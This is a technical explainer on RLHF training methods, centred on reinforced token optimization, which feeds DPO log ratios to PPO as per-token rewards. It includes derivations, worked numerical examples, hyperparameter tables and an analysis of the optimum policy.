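# DPO log ratios as per-token rewards for PPO

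## Sequence-level rewards, PPO and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its replies. In the usual version, the language model writes a whole reply, a second network gives that reply one score, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) proposes a variant, reinforced token optimization (RTO), that gives a reward at every token (a word or piece of a word). These rewards come from a copy of the language model that has already been trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). Using DPO to supply rewards for PPO is slightly odd, because DPO was meant to make reinforcement learning unnecessary.

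### Preference pairs and the reward model

Training starts from a language model already fine-tuned on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A frozen copy of that model serves as the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The copy that continues to learn is the *policy*, $\pi$, which assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far.

Human judgments are collected as comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early use of PPO on language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labelers to pick the best of four texts, because people in early trials had trouble giving consistent scores on an absolute scale. Comparisons are also noisy. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, compared with 25% for random guessing. DPO and RTO both use pairs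 of replies to a prompt $x$, where $y^w$ is the preferred reply and $y^l$ is the rejected one.

To get from choices to numbers, the field mostly relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It assumes that each reply has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring $y^1$ to $y^2$ is

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^1)}}{e^{r(x,y^1)}+e^{r(x,y^2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^1)-r(x,y^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

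If two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward reply's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every reply to a given prompt would not change the predicted choices. DPO depends on this property.

A *sequence-level reward model* is a network $r_\phi$ that estimates the hidden reward. Developers usually take the SFT model, put a linear layer on top that outputs a single number, and fit it to the pairs by minimizing

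$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^w)-r_\phi(x,y^l)\big)\big].$$

The loss falls as the preferred replies' scores rise relative to those of the rejected ones. The output is a single score for the complete reply that doesn't show which words contributed to it.

### Text as a chain of states and actions

Language models write one token at a time, and reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe such a process, the Markov decision process. The state at step $h$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $s_h = (x, y_{1:h-1})$. The action is the next token, $a_h = y_h$. Once the policy has picked a token there is no further chance involved: the next state is the old text with the new token on the end. The chain stops at a special end token or at a length limit $H$. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

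$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}).$$

A coarser description treats the whole reply as a single action, after which the episode ends. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem. The sequence-level reward model fits this description, while PPO works step by step. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch an "interesting contradiction" in ordinary RLHF, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that it may be one reason why open-source PPO performs below its potential.

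### PPO on a language model

The aim of the reinforcement learning stage is a policy whose replies score well without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own replies. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves too far from the reference model can get high scores for bad replies. Ziegler and colleagues add that the penalty keeps some randomness in the policy. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic,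 since they asked labelers to judge only style.

Before PPO was used this way, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In PPO, the current policy first produces a batch of samples, which here are replies to prompts. The algorithm then makes several passes of gradient updates over that batch, discards it and samples again. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch of 512 or 1,024 replies, and used two million replies in all.

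Repeated passes save samples, but after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the replies. PPO therefore tracks, for each token, the ratio $\rho_t = \pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ of its present probability to its probability at sampling time, and maximizes the clipped objective

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big].$$

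$\hat{A}_t$ is the token's estimated *advantage*, which measures how much better the outcome was after that token than the policy's average from that state. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective gains nothing from raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20%, or from lowering the probability of one with a negative advantage by more than 20%. Because of the minimum, a ratio that has moved in the wrong direction still counts in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues got 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. Clipping limits the distance from the policy before the current round of updates, whereas the KL penalty limits the distance from the frozen reference model over the whole run.

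The advantage needs a baseline, and that is the job of the *critic*, a separate network in most language-model pipelines. It outputs $V(s)$, a prediction of the total reward still to come from state $s$, and training shrinks its squared error. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. From the critic's outputs PPO computes a prediction error at each token,

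$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive when the reward plus the new outlook beats the old outlook. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine these errors into the estimate that PPO usually takes for $\hat{A}_t$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

This is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). A token gets credit for its own prediction error and for the errors after it, with weights that shrink with distance. The discount $\gamma$ is often 1 for language models, as it was for Ziegler and colleagues. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights fade. Lower values add bias, and higher values add noise.

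All of this assumes a reward $r_t$ at every step, while the reward model supplies one number per reply. The common solution is to put that number on the last token. The KL penalty, by contrast, splits up by token. Its size at token $h$ depends on the log ratio of the policy to the reference model there,

$$k_h = \log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)}.$$

In this notation, the reward that Zhong and colleagues find in open-source PPO code, such as the OpenRLHF and TRL libraries, is

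$$r_{\text{ppo}}(s_h,y_h) = \begin{cases} -\beta k_h & \text{for every token before the last},\\[1ex] -\beta k_H + r_{\text{MLE}}(x,y) & \text{for the last token}, \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{MLE}}$ is the fitted sequence-level reward model. Every token carries its own share of the KL penalty, and only the last one receives the learned score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the usual arrangement.

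Suppose a 200-token reply has a score of 2.0 and $\beta$ is 0.05, a value that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used in most of its runs. At a token where the policy's probability is twice the reference model's, the penalty is $0.05 \times \log 2$, or about 0.035. Tokens 1 to 199 receive only small amounts like this, while token 200 also receives the score of 2.0. Some of the small amounts are bonuses, because the log ratio is negative wherever the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does. The log ratio has to be zero or more only on average, over many of the policy's own samples.

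Since the $k_h$ sum to the log ratio of the whole reply, these rewards add up to $r_{\text{MLE}}(x,y) - \beta\sum_h k_h$, as the objective requires. But the part of the reward that reflects human preference is given only at the end, so the critic and GAE have to assign credit for it to the earlier tokens.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from the same KL-regularized objective and avoid the reinforcement learning stage by solving it on paper. Fix a prompt and any reward $r$. Flipping the sign and dividing by $\beta$ turns the maximization into

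$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all replies. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one. The expression then becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

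$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy is the reference model with its replies reweighted by reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a reply's relative probability by $e$, about 2.7.

Nobody can compute this directly, since $Z(x)$ runs over every possible reply. The trick is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

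$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Any reward is therefore, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the log ratio between its own optimal policy and the reference model. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two replies to the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. Put a trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $u_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the part of the reward that remains. The DPO loss is then

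$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y^w) - u_\theta(x,y^l)\big)\big].$$

This is the earlier reward-model loss with log ratios in place of the scores. Training needs only the stored pairs and the two language models, so it requires no critic and no sampling. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to that of the rejected one, most strongly when the current log ratios rank the pair wrongly. The preferred reply can still become less likely in absolute terms. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues report that when SFT comes before DPO, the log ratios of both replies fall during training while the gap between them widens.

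DPO training produces a language model that is also a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference model gives every reply a nonzero probability, any reward has exactly one equivalent reward in the log-ratio form, and the two differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. The equality with $\pi^*$ is exact only in theory, because a real DPO model is trained on finitely many noisy pairs. Its log ratios are therefore estimates, like the scores of any other reward model.

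### The log ratio, token by token

Both models in the ratio build the probability of a reply by multiplying token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$u_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)}.$$

The left side is the reply's reward in DPO, and the right side is a list of numbers, one per token, computed by running the two models over the text.

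The DPO loss depends on the sum of a reply's per-token log ratios, not on how that sum is divided among the tokens. Suppose that in a three-token reply the DPO model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.25, 0.4 and 0.9. The log ratios are about 0.69, −0.69 and 0, which add up to zero. A reply on which the two models agree at every token also adds up to zero, so the loss treats the two replies alike. The preference pairs determine only sums of token rewards. The split among tokens comes from the model's factorization, since a language model has to assign a probability at each position and so expresses whatever it learns about whole replies as specific amounts on particular tokens. Whether it assigns those amounts to the right tokens is an empirical question.

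Two groups worked out a token-level reading of DPO in April 2024, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues and, concurrently, Zhong and colleagues. Both replace the single hidden reward in the Bradley-Terry model with a sum of token rewards, redo the derivation with tokens as actions, and arrive at the same loss. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues also derives what a single token's log ratio means at the optimum:

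$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)} = r(s_h,y_h) + V^*(s_{h+1}) - V^*(s_h),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best expected total, net of the KL penalty, that any policy can still collect from state $s$. A token can thus have a high log ratio without earning any reward itself, if it leads to a state with better prospects.

As an illustration, the researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. In a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters, the token log ratios stood out at both false statements and stayed at about the same level elsewhere. This is one hand-made example, and the researchers call the evidence qualitative. They also used the token-level interpretation to explain and improve search during generation, where the model compares several continuations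 before choosing one. Zhong and colleagues used it to give a learned score to the steps that PPO's usual reward leaves without one.

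## Reinforced token optimization step by step

Zhong and colleagues describe two versions of RTO. Algorithm 1 is an idealized version for their sample-efficiency theorem, and Algorithm 2 is the one they ran on language models. Algorithm 2 first produces the models that score text, then runs a loop in which PPO trains the policy on those scores.

### Preparing the scorers

The first step is ordinary DPO. In their main experiment, Zhong and colleagues took an open-source SFT version of Llama-3-8B and trained a copy of it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with rated replies. They used a binarized edition, which labels one reply per prompt as preferred and one as rejected but doesn't mark which words made the difference. For example, one prompt asks which animal has two hands, a hyrax or a dog. The preferred reply explains that neither has hands, while the rejected reply says the question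 may not be coherent and suggests asking which animal has four legs instead.

After this training, the DPO model, $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$, stays frozen, and RTO uses it only to score text. The project's Hugging Face account, RTO-RL, hosts the model for download.

The second scorer is a sequence-level reward model, $r_{\text{MLE}}$, trained on the same pairs. It can be much smaller than the policy. Zhong and colleagues built theirs from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A reward model of this kind from zkshan2002, the account that hosts the RTO code, has 1.24 billion parameters. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so it is small too.

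In Algorithm 2, the policy starts with the SFT model's weights, so $\pi_0 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The DPO model, which has already learned from the preferences, influences the policy only through the rewards.

### One round of training

Round $t$ of the loop runs as follows. Algorithm 2 treats steps 5 and 6 as a single call to a PPO trainer.

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the preference dataset and ignore the stored replies.
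2. Have the current policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, write a reply to each prompt.
3. Run the frozen DPO and reference models over each finished reply and record the log probability that each of them gives to every token in it.
4. Compute a reward for every token from these log probabilities and the policy's own, and add the sequence-level score at the last token.
5. Use the critic and GAE to turn the rewards into advantages.
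6. Update the policy and the critic with PPO, which produces $\pi_t$.

Step 3 is much faster than generating text because the reply already exists, so a language model can process all of the reply's tokens in one pass. RTO needs only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy chose.

Step 4 computes the rewards using the policy as it was when it generated the replies, and the rewards stay fixed during the PPO updates in step 6. In the first round, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the KL penalty is zero at every token and the reward consists of the DPO log ratios and the final score.

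### The reward formula

Equation 4.7 of the paper gives the reward for step 4:

$$r_{\text{rto}}(s_h,y_h) = \begin{cases} \beta_1 \log\dfrac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)} - \beta_2 \log\dfrac{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)} & \text{if } h \le H-1,\\[3ex] \beta_1 \log\dfrac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)} - \beta_2 \log\dfrac{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)} + \beta_3\, r_{\text{MLE}}(x,y) & \text{if } h = H. \end{cases}$$

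Setting $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = 1$ gives the standard PPO reward. The first term, the log-ratio reward, is new. It is positive for tokens that DPO training made more likely in their context and negative for those it made less likely.

Zhong and colleagues justify the first term by adding up the optimal policy's log ratios over a whole reply. The values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

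$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,y_h) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)} + V^*(s_1).$$

$V^*(s_1)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two replies, as $Z(x)$ does in the derivation of DPO. The log ratios therefore predict the same choices as the true token rewards.

The cancellation works because the chosen token determines the next state. If the model consulted a search engine in the middle of a reply, the next state would also depend on the search results, and the sum would contain a random remainder. Equation 4.7 is also an approximation, because $\pi^*$ is unavailable and Zhong and colleagues use the DPO model in its place. PPO then relies on the DPO model's scores for replies that were not in its training data.

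The three coefficients set the weights of the terms.

$\beta_1$ scales the log-ratio reward. DPO has its own coefficient, which was 0.1 in these experiments. If $\beta_1$ were also 0.1, a reply's log-ratio rewards would add up to exactly the reward that the DPO loss fitted to the preference pairs. On UltraFeedback, Zhong and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.05, so they add up to half that reward.

$\beta_2$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. It works as in standard PPO, and Zhong and colleagues recommend choosing it the same way. Its size relative to $\beta_1$ helps determine how far the best policy is from the reference model.

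The coefficient $\beta_3$ weights the sequence-level score, and setting it to 0 removes the score. Zhong and colleagues include the score because it helps prevent extremely long or short replies. They set $\beta_3$ to 1 whenever they use the score and point out that this loses no generality. Multiplying all three coefficients by ten would multiply every reply's total reward by ten and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

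This leaves $\beta_1$ as the only extra coefficient to tune. Zhong and colleagues recommend a small value, so that the DPO reward does not dominate, and expect it to need little tuning. They report results for only one value per dataset, which is little evidence of how sensitive RTO is to the choice. Whether a value is small enough also depends on reply length, because the token rewards add up. With $\beta_1 = 0.05$, an average log ratio of 0.1 over 400 tokens gives a total reward of 2, which may well be as large as the sequence-level score.

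### A four-token reply

This example uses a four-token reply, whose last token is the end token, and the UltraFeedback coefficients $\beta_1 = 0.05$, $\beta_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta_3 = 1$. The probabilities and the sequence-level score of 0.80 are invented.

| Token | Reference | DPO | Policy | Log-ratio reward | KL term | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.0347 | −0.0022 | | 0.0324 |
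| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.36 | −0.0549 | −0.0018 | | −0.0568 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.0091 | 0.0022 | | 0.0113 |
| 4 (end) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.0203 | −0.0010 | 0.80 | 0.8193 |

For the first token, the DPO model's probability is twice the reference model's, so the log-ratio reward is $0.05 \times \ln 2$, or 0.0347. The policy's probability is 1.25 times the reference model's, so the penalty is $0.01 \times \ln 1.25$, or 0.0022. The token's net reward is the difference, about 0.032.

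At the second token, DPO training cut the probability from 0.30 to 0.10, while the policy has raised it to 0.36. The log-ratio and KL terms are both negative, so the token's reward is about −0.057. The third token gets a small bonus from the KL term because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. The end token gets a log-ratio reward like any other token, plus the score of 0.80.

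The rewards add up to about 0.806. Almost all of that comes from the sequence-level score, because the gains and losses on individual tokens mostly cancel. Under the standard PPO reward with the same KL coefficient, the first three tokens would have received only their KL terms.

### From rewards to an update

The policy does not learn from these rewards directly. PPO first computes advantages from them, with the critic's predictions as the baseline. Suppose that the critic predicts 0.70 of reward still to come at each of the four states, and that the discount $\gamma$ is 1. The prediction errors for the first three tokens are then equal to their rewards, because the outlook before and after each token is the same. Nothing follows the end token, so its error is $0.8193 - 0.70 = 0.1193$. With the GAE parameter $\lambda$ at 0.95, the advantages follow by working backwards from the end:

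$$\begin{aligned}
\hat{A}_4 &= 0.1193,\\
\hat{A}_3 &= 0.0113 + 0.95\times 0.1193 \approx 0.125,\\
\hat{A}_2 &= -0.0568 + 0.95\times 0.125 \approx 0.062,\\
\hat{A}_1 &= 0.0324 + 0.95\times 0.062 \approx 0.091.
\end{aligned}$$

The second token has a negative reward but a positive advantage, because the reply as a whole ended better than the critic had predicted. Its advantage is only about half the third token's.

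Zhong and colleagues also normalize the advantages, which usually means subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. If these four tokens were the entire batch, the normalized advantages would be about −0.32, −1.49, 1.01 and 0.80, and PPO would push the second token's probability down. A real batch has 128 replies, so the average is taken over many thousands of tokens, but a token's probability still tends to rise or fall according to how its advantage compares with that average.

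The clip coefficient of 0.2 then limits the incentive to change a token's probability within one round. The objective stops rewarding an increase in the third token's probability once it has risen from 0.40 to 0.48, and a decrease in the second token's once it has fallen from 0.36 to about 0.29. The DPO model gave the third token a probability of 0.60 and the second 0.10, so the policy would need several rounds to reach those values, if the rewards kept favoring these changes.

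The critic has more to predict than in standard PPO, because its target at each state includes the log-ratio rewards of all remaining tokens as well as the final score. It starts as a copy of the sequence-level reward model, which was trained only to produce the score, so it has to learn to predict the log-ratio rewards during the PPO stage.

### Settings in the two experiments

Zhong and colleagues ran RTO on UltraFeedback and, in a smaller experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts. The second experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The table lists the settings for both RTO runs and for the standard PPO run on UltraFeedback.

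| Setting | RTO, UltraFeedback | PPO, UltraFeedback | RTO, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | Pythia-2.8B |
| Coefficient in DPO training | 0.1 | no DPO model | 0.1 |
| $\beta_1$, log-ratio reward | 0.05 | none | 0.1 |
| $\beta_2$, KL penalty | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| $\beta_3$, sequence-level score | 1 | 1 (as in standard PPO) | not listed |
| Sequence-level reward model | 1B | 8B | not listed |
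| Policy learning rate | 5e-7 | 8e-7 | 3e-6 |
| Critic learning rate | 9e-6 | 9e-6 | not listed |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 1,024 prompt, 1,024 reply | 1,024 prompt, 1,024 reply | 512 in total |
| GAE $\lambda$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | not listed |
| Clip coefficient | 0.2 | 0.2 | not listed |
| Epochs over the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhong and colleagues trained the DPO model on UltraFeedback with a learning rate of 5e-7 and a batch size of 256. They stopped every UltraFeedback run after one epoch because they saw little gain from further training.

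The two UltraFeedback columns differ in more than the reward formula. Standard PPO used a reward model and critic of about 8 billion parameters, compared with about 1 billion for RTO. It also used a higher learning rate for the policy. A difference in results between the two runs therefore can't be attributed to the log-ratio reward alone.

The RTO settings for the summarization experiment include neither a sequence-level reward model nor a value for $\beta_3$. Read literally, they give the last token's reward the same two terms as every other token's, and the DPO model is the only source of learned reward. The log-ratio reward had its full DPO scale of 0.1, and the KL coefficient was 0.05, five times its value on UltraFeedback, so the ratio of $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$ fell from 5 to 2. Zhong and colleagues call 0.05 the initial KL coefficient, which suggests that the code could adjust it during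 training. The two experiments tested somewhat different versions of RTO, so success on summaries is weak evidence for the version that adds a sequence-level reward.

### Reward normalization

The coefficients in the table may differ from the effective weights during training, because the code also rescales rewards. Zhong and colleagues built RTO on the OpenRLHF library and used several of its standard techniques to stabilize PPO, including reward normalization, advantage normalization and a clipped critic loss. *OpenRLHF* (2024) compares four libraries and lists such "PPO implementation tricks" for only two, OpenRLHF and TRL.

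Normalizing a reward usually means subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$. The effect on RTO depends on which rewards are normalized, and Zhong and colleagues do not specify this.

One possibility is that the code normalizes only the sequence-level score. The last token then receives

$$\beta_3\,\frac{r_{\text{MLE}}(x,y)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

in addition to its log-ratio reward and KL term. Subtracting $\mu$ changes the total of every reply by the same amount and does not affect which replies are best. Dividing by $\sigma$ does matter, because it shrinks or stretches the score while the other two terms stay as they were. Measured against the raw score, the effective coefficients are

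$$\frac{\sigma\beta_1}{\beta_3} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sigma\beta_2}{\beta_3}.$$

If the raw scores had a standard deviation of 3.5, $\beta_1 = 0.05$ and $\beta_2 = 0.01$ would act like 0.175 and 0.035. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they would act like 0.025 and 0.005. The ratio of $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$ is 5 in both cases, but the weight of the DPO model relative to the sequence-level reward model differs by a factor of seven. A developer who copies $\beta_1 = 0.05$ but uses a different reward model, or turns normalization off, may be training on a noticeably different reward.

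The other possibility is that the code normalizes the combined reward token by token. This scales all three terms by the same factor, so their relative weights don't change. But it also subtracts the mean $\mu$ from every token's reward, so a reply of $n$ tokens loses $n\mu$ in total, a term that Equation 4.7 doesn't have. This penalizes longer replies if the mean is positive and favors them if it is negative.

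Advantage normalization is less of a concern for the coefficients. It is applied after the three terms are combined, so it removes the overall scale of the rewards from the policy update but preserves the proportions between $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$. If every reward and critic prediction were ten times larger, the normalized advantages would be the same.

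## Which policy the combined reward favours

RTO uses the DPO model's log ratios to reward the policy for agreeing with that model. For one choice of coefficients, PPO training would only reproduce the DPO model, using much more compute than DPO alone. With the coefficients that Zhong and colleagues used, the combined reward favours a different policy.

### The optimum in closed form

The token log ratios in Equation 4.7 sum to the log ratio of the whole reply, so PPO maximizes

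$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta_3\, r_{\text{MLE}}(x,y) - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Only the total matters here, because moving part of it from one token to another leaves the best policy unchanged. The objective has the same form as the one behind DPO, with $\beta_2$ as the KL coefficient and the other two terms as the reward. The same steps therefore give the optimum:

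$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta_3\, r_{\text{MLE}}(x,y)}{\beta_2}\right).$$

Write $w = \beta_1/\beta_2$ for the relative weight of the log-ratio reward. Without the sequence-level score, taking logarithms gives

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x) = w\log\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x) + (1-w)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - \log Z(x).$$

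At $w=0$ the best policy is the reference model, and at $w=1$ it is the DPO model, as the objection predicts. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two. Values above 1 extrapolate past the DPO model, in the direction in which DPO training moved the reference model. In RTO, $w$ was 5 on UltraFeedback and 2 on summarization.

An example with probabilities invented for this report shows the size of the effect. Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the DPO model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, which multiplies the first reply's probability by 1.2 and the second's by 0.8. At $w=5$ the unnormalized weights are $0.5\times1.2^5 \approx 1.244$ and $0.5\times0.8^5 \approx 0.164$, so the first reply's probability after normalizing is about 0.88.

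| Relative weight $w$ | Probability of the first reply | Probability of the second reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Extrapolation is equivalent to loosening the KL penalty. The UltraFeedback run used half of the DPO model's fitted reward with a KL coefficient of 0.01, which has the same optimum as using the full reward with a coefficient of 0.02. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, DPO with a coefficient of 0.02 would find the same policy, and PPO would be unnecessary.

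Raising $w$ from 1 to 5 also adds no information about human preferences. The log ratios rank the replies in the same order, and the larger weight only makes the policy favour the higher-ranked replies more strongly. If people prefer the second reply in the example, extrapolation turns the policy's slight preference for the wrong reply into a strong one.

The danger is clearest with rare tokens. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the DPO model gives it 0.01, so the combined probability of the alternatives falls from 0.999 to 0.990. Applied to this one choice with $w=5$, the formula gives the rare token a probability of about 99%, compared with 1% under the DPO model.

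### What the sequence-level score adds

In the UltraFeedback run, $\beta_3/\beta_2$ is 100. With the nominal coefficients, a raw score 0.05 higher multiplies a reply's relative probability by $e^5$, about 148. The log-ratio reward in the two-reply example contributes a factor of only 7.6. A small difference in score can therefore overturn the DPO model's preference, so the full optimum doesn't have to lie on the line through the reference and DPO models.

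Whether the score changes the direction depends on how much the two scorers disagree. If both had fitted the Bradley-Terry model perfectly to their shared preference pairs, the score would equal the DPO reward up to a term for the prompt, $r_{\text{MLE}} = 0.1\log(\pi_{\text{dpo}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + c(x)$. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{5+10}.$$

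Under the same assumption, standard PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01 has an exponent of 10. Both methods would then favour policies far beyond the DPO model in the same direction, with RTO's somewhat further out. In practice the scorers are different networks that make different errors, so the score can correct the log ratios on some replies and push the policy in the wrong direction on others.

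RTO's code may normalize the score, which can shrink the score's share of the combined reward. If the score's standard deviation is 3.5, dividing by it reduces the 10 in the exponent to about 2.9.

The formula describes where unlimited training would end, so PPO is also unlikely to reach such an extreme optimum in one epoch. The formula still answers the objection, because it shows that nothing in the reward stops the policy at the DPO model.

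### The link to distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and the teacher shows at each position which next tokens it would have chosen. At $w=1$ and without a sequence-level score, RTO's objective is on-policy distillation from the DPO model, because the reference model cancels:

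$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

Maximizing the average of the right-hand side minimizes the KL divergence from the policy to the DPO model.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, extend this to other weights. Their theorem equates RLHF on a DPO reward with distillation from a combined teacher. At each position, this teacher takes the logits of the two models (their raw outputs before conversion to probabilities), adds $w$ times the DPO model's to $1-w$ times the reference model's, and converts the result to probabilities $q_w$. The student then minimizes

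$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_h \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,q_w(\cdot\mid s_h)\big).$$

The practical advantage is that the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas RTO's reward scores only the token the policy sampled.

The equivalence is exact only at $w=1$, if the student is free to change which prefixes it visits. At any other weight, the combined probabilities $\pi_{\text{dpo}}^{\,w}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-w}$ do not sum to 1 at each position and need a normalizer $Z_w(s_h)$. Dividing the RLHF objective by $\beta_2$ and expanding it token by token gives

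$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_h \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,q_w(\cdot\mid s_h)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_h \log Z_w(s_h).$$

Distillation omits the last term, which rewards the policy for reaching prefixes where the DPO and reference models disagree.

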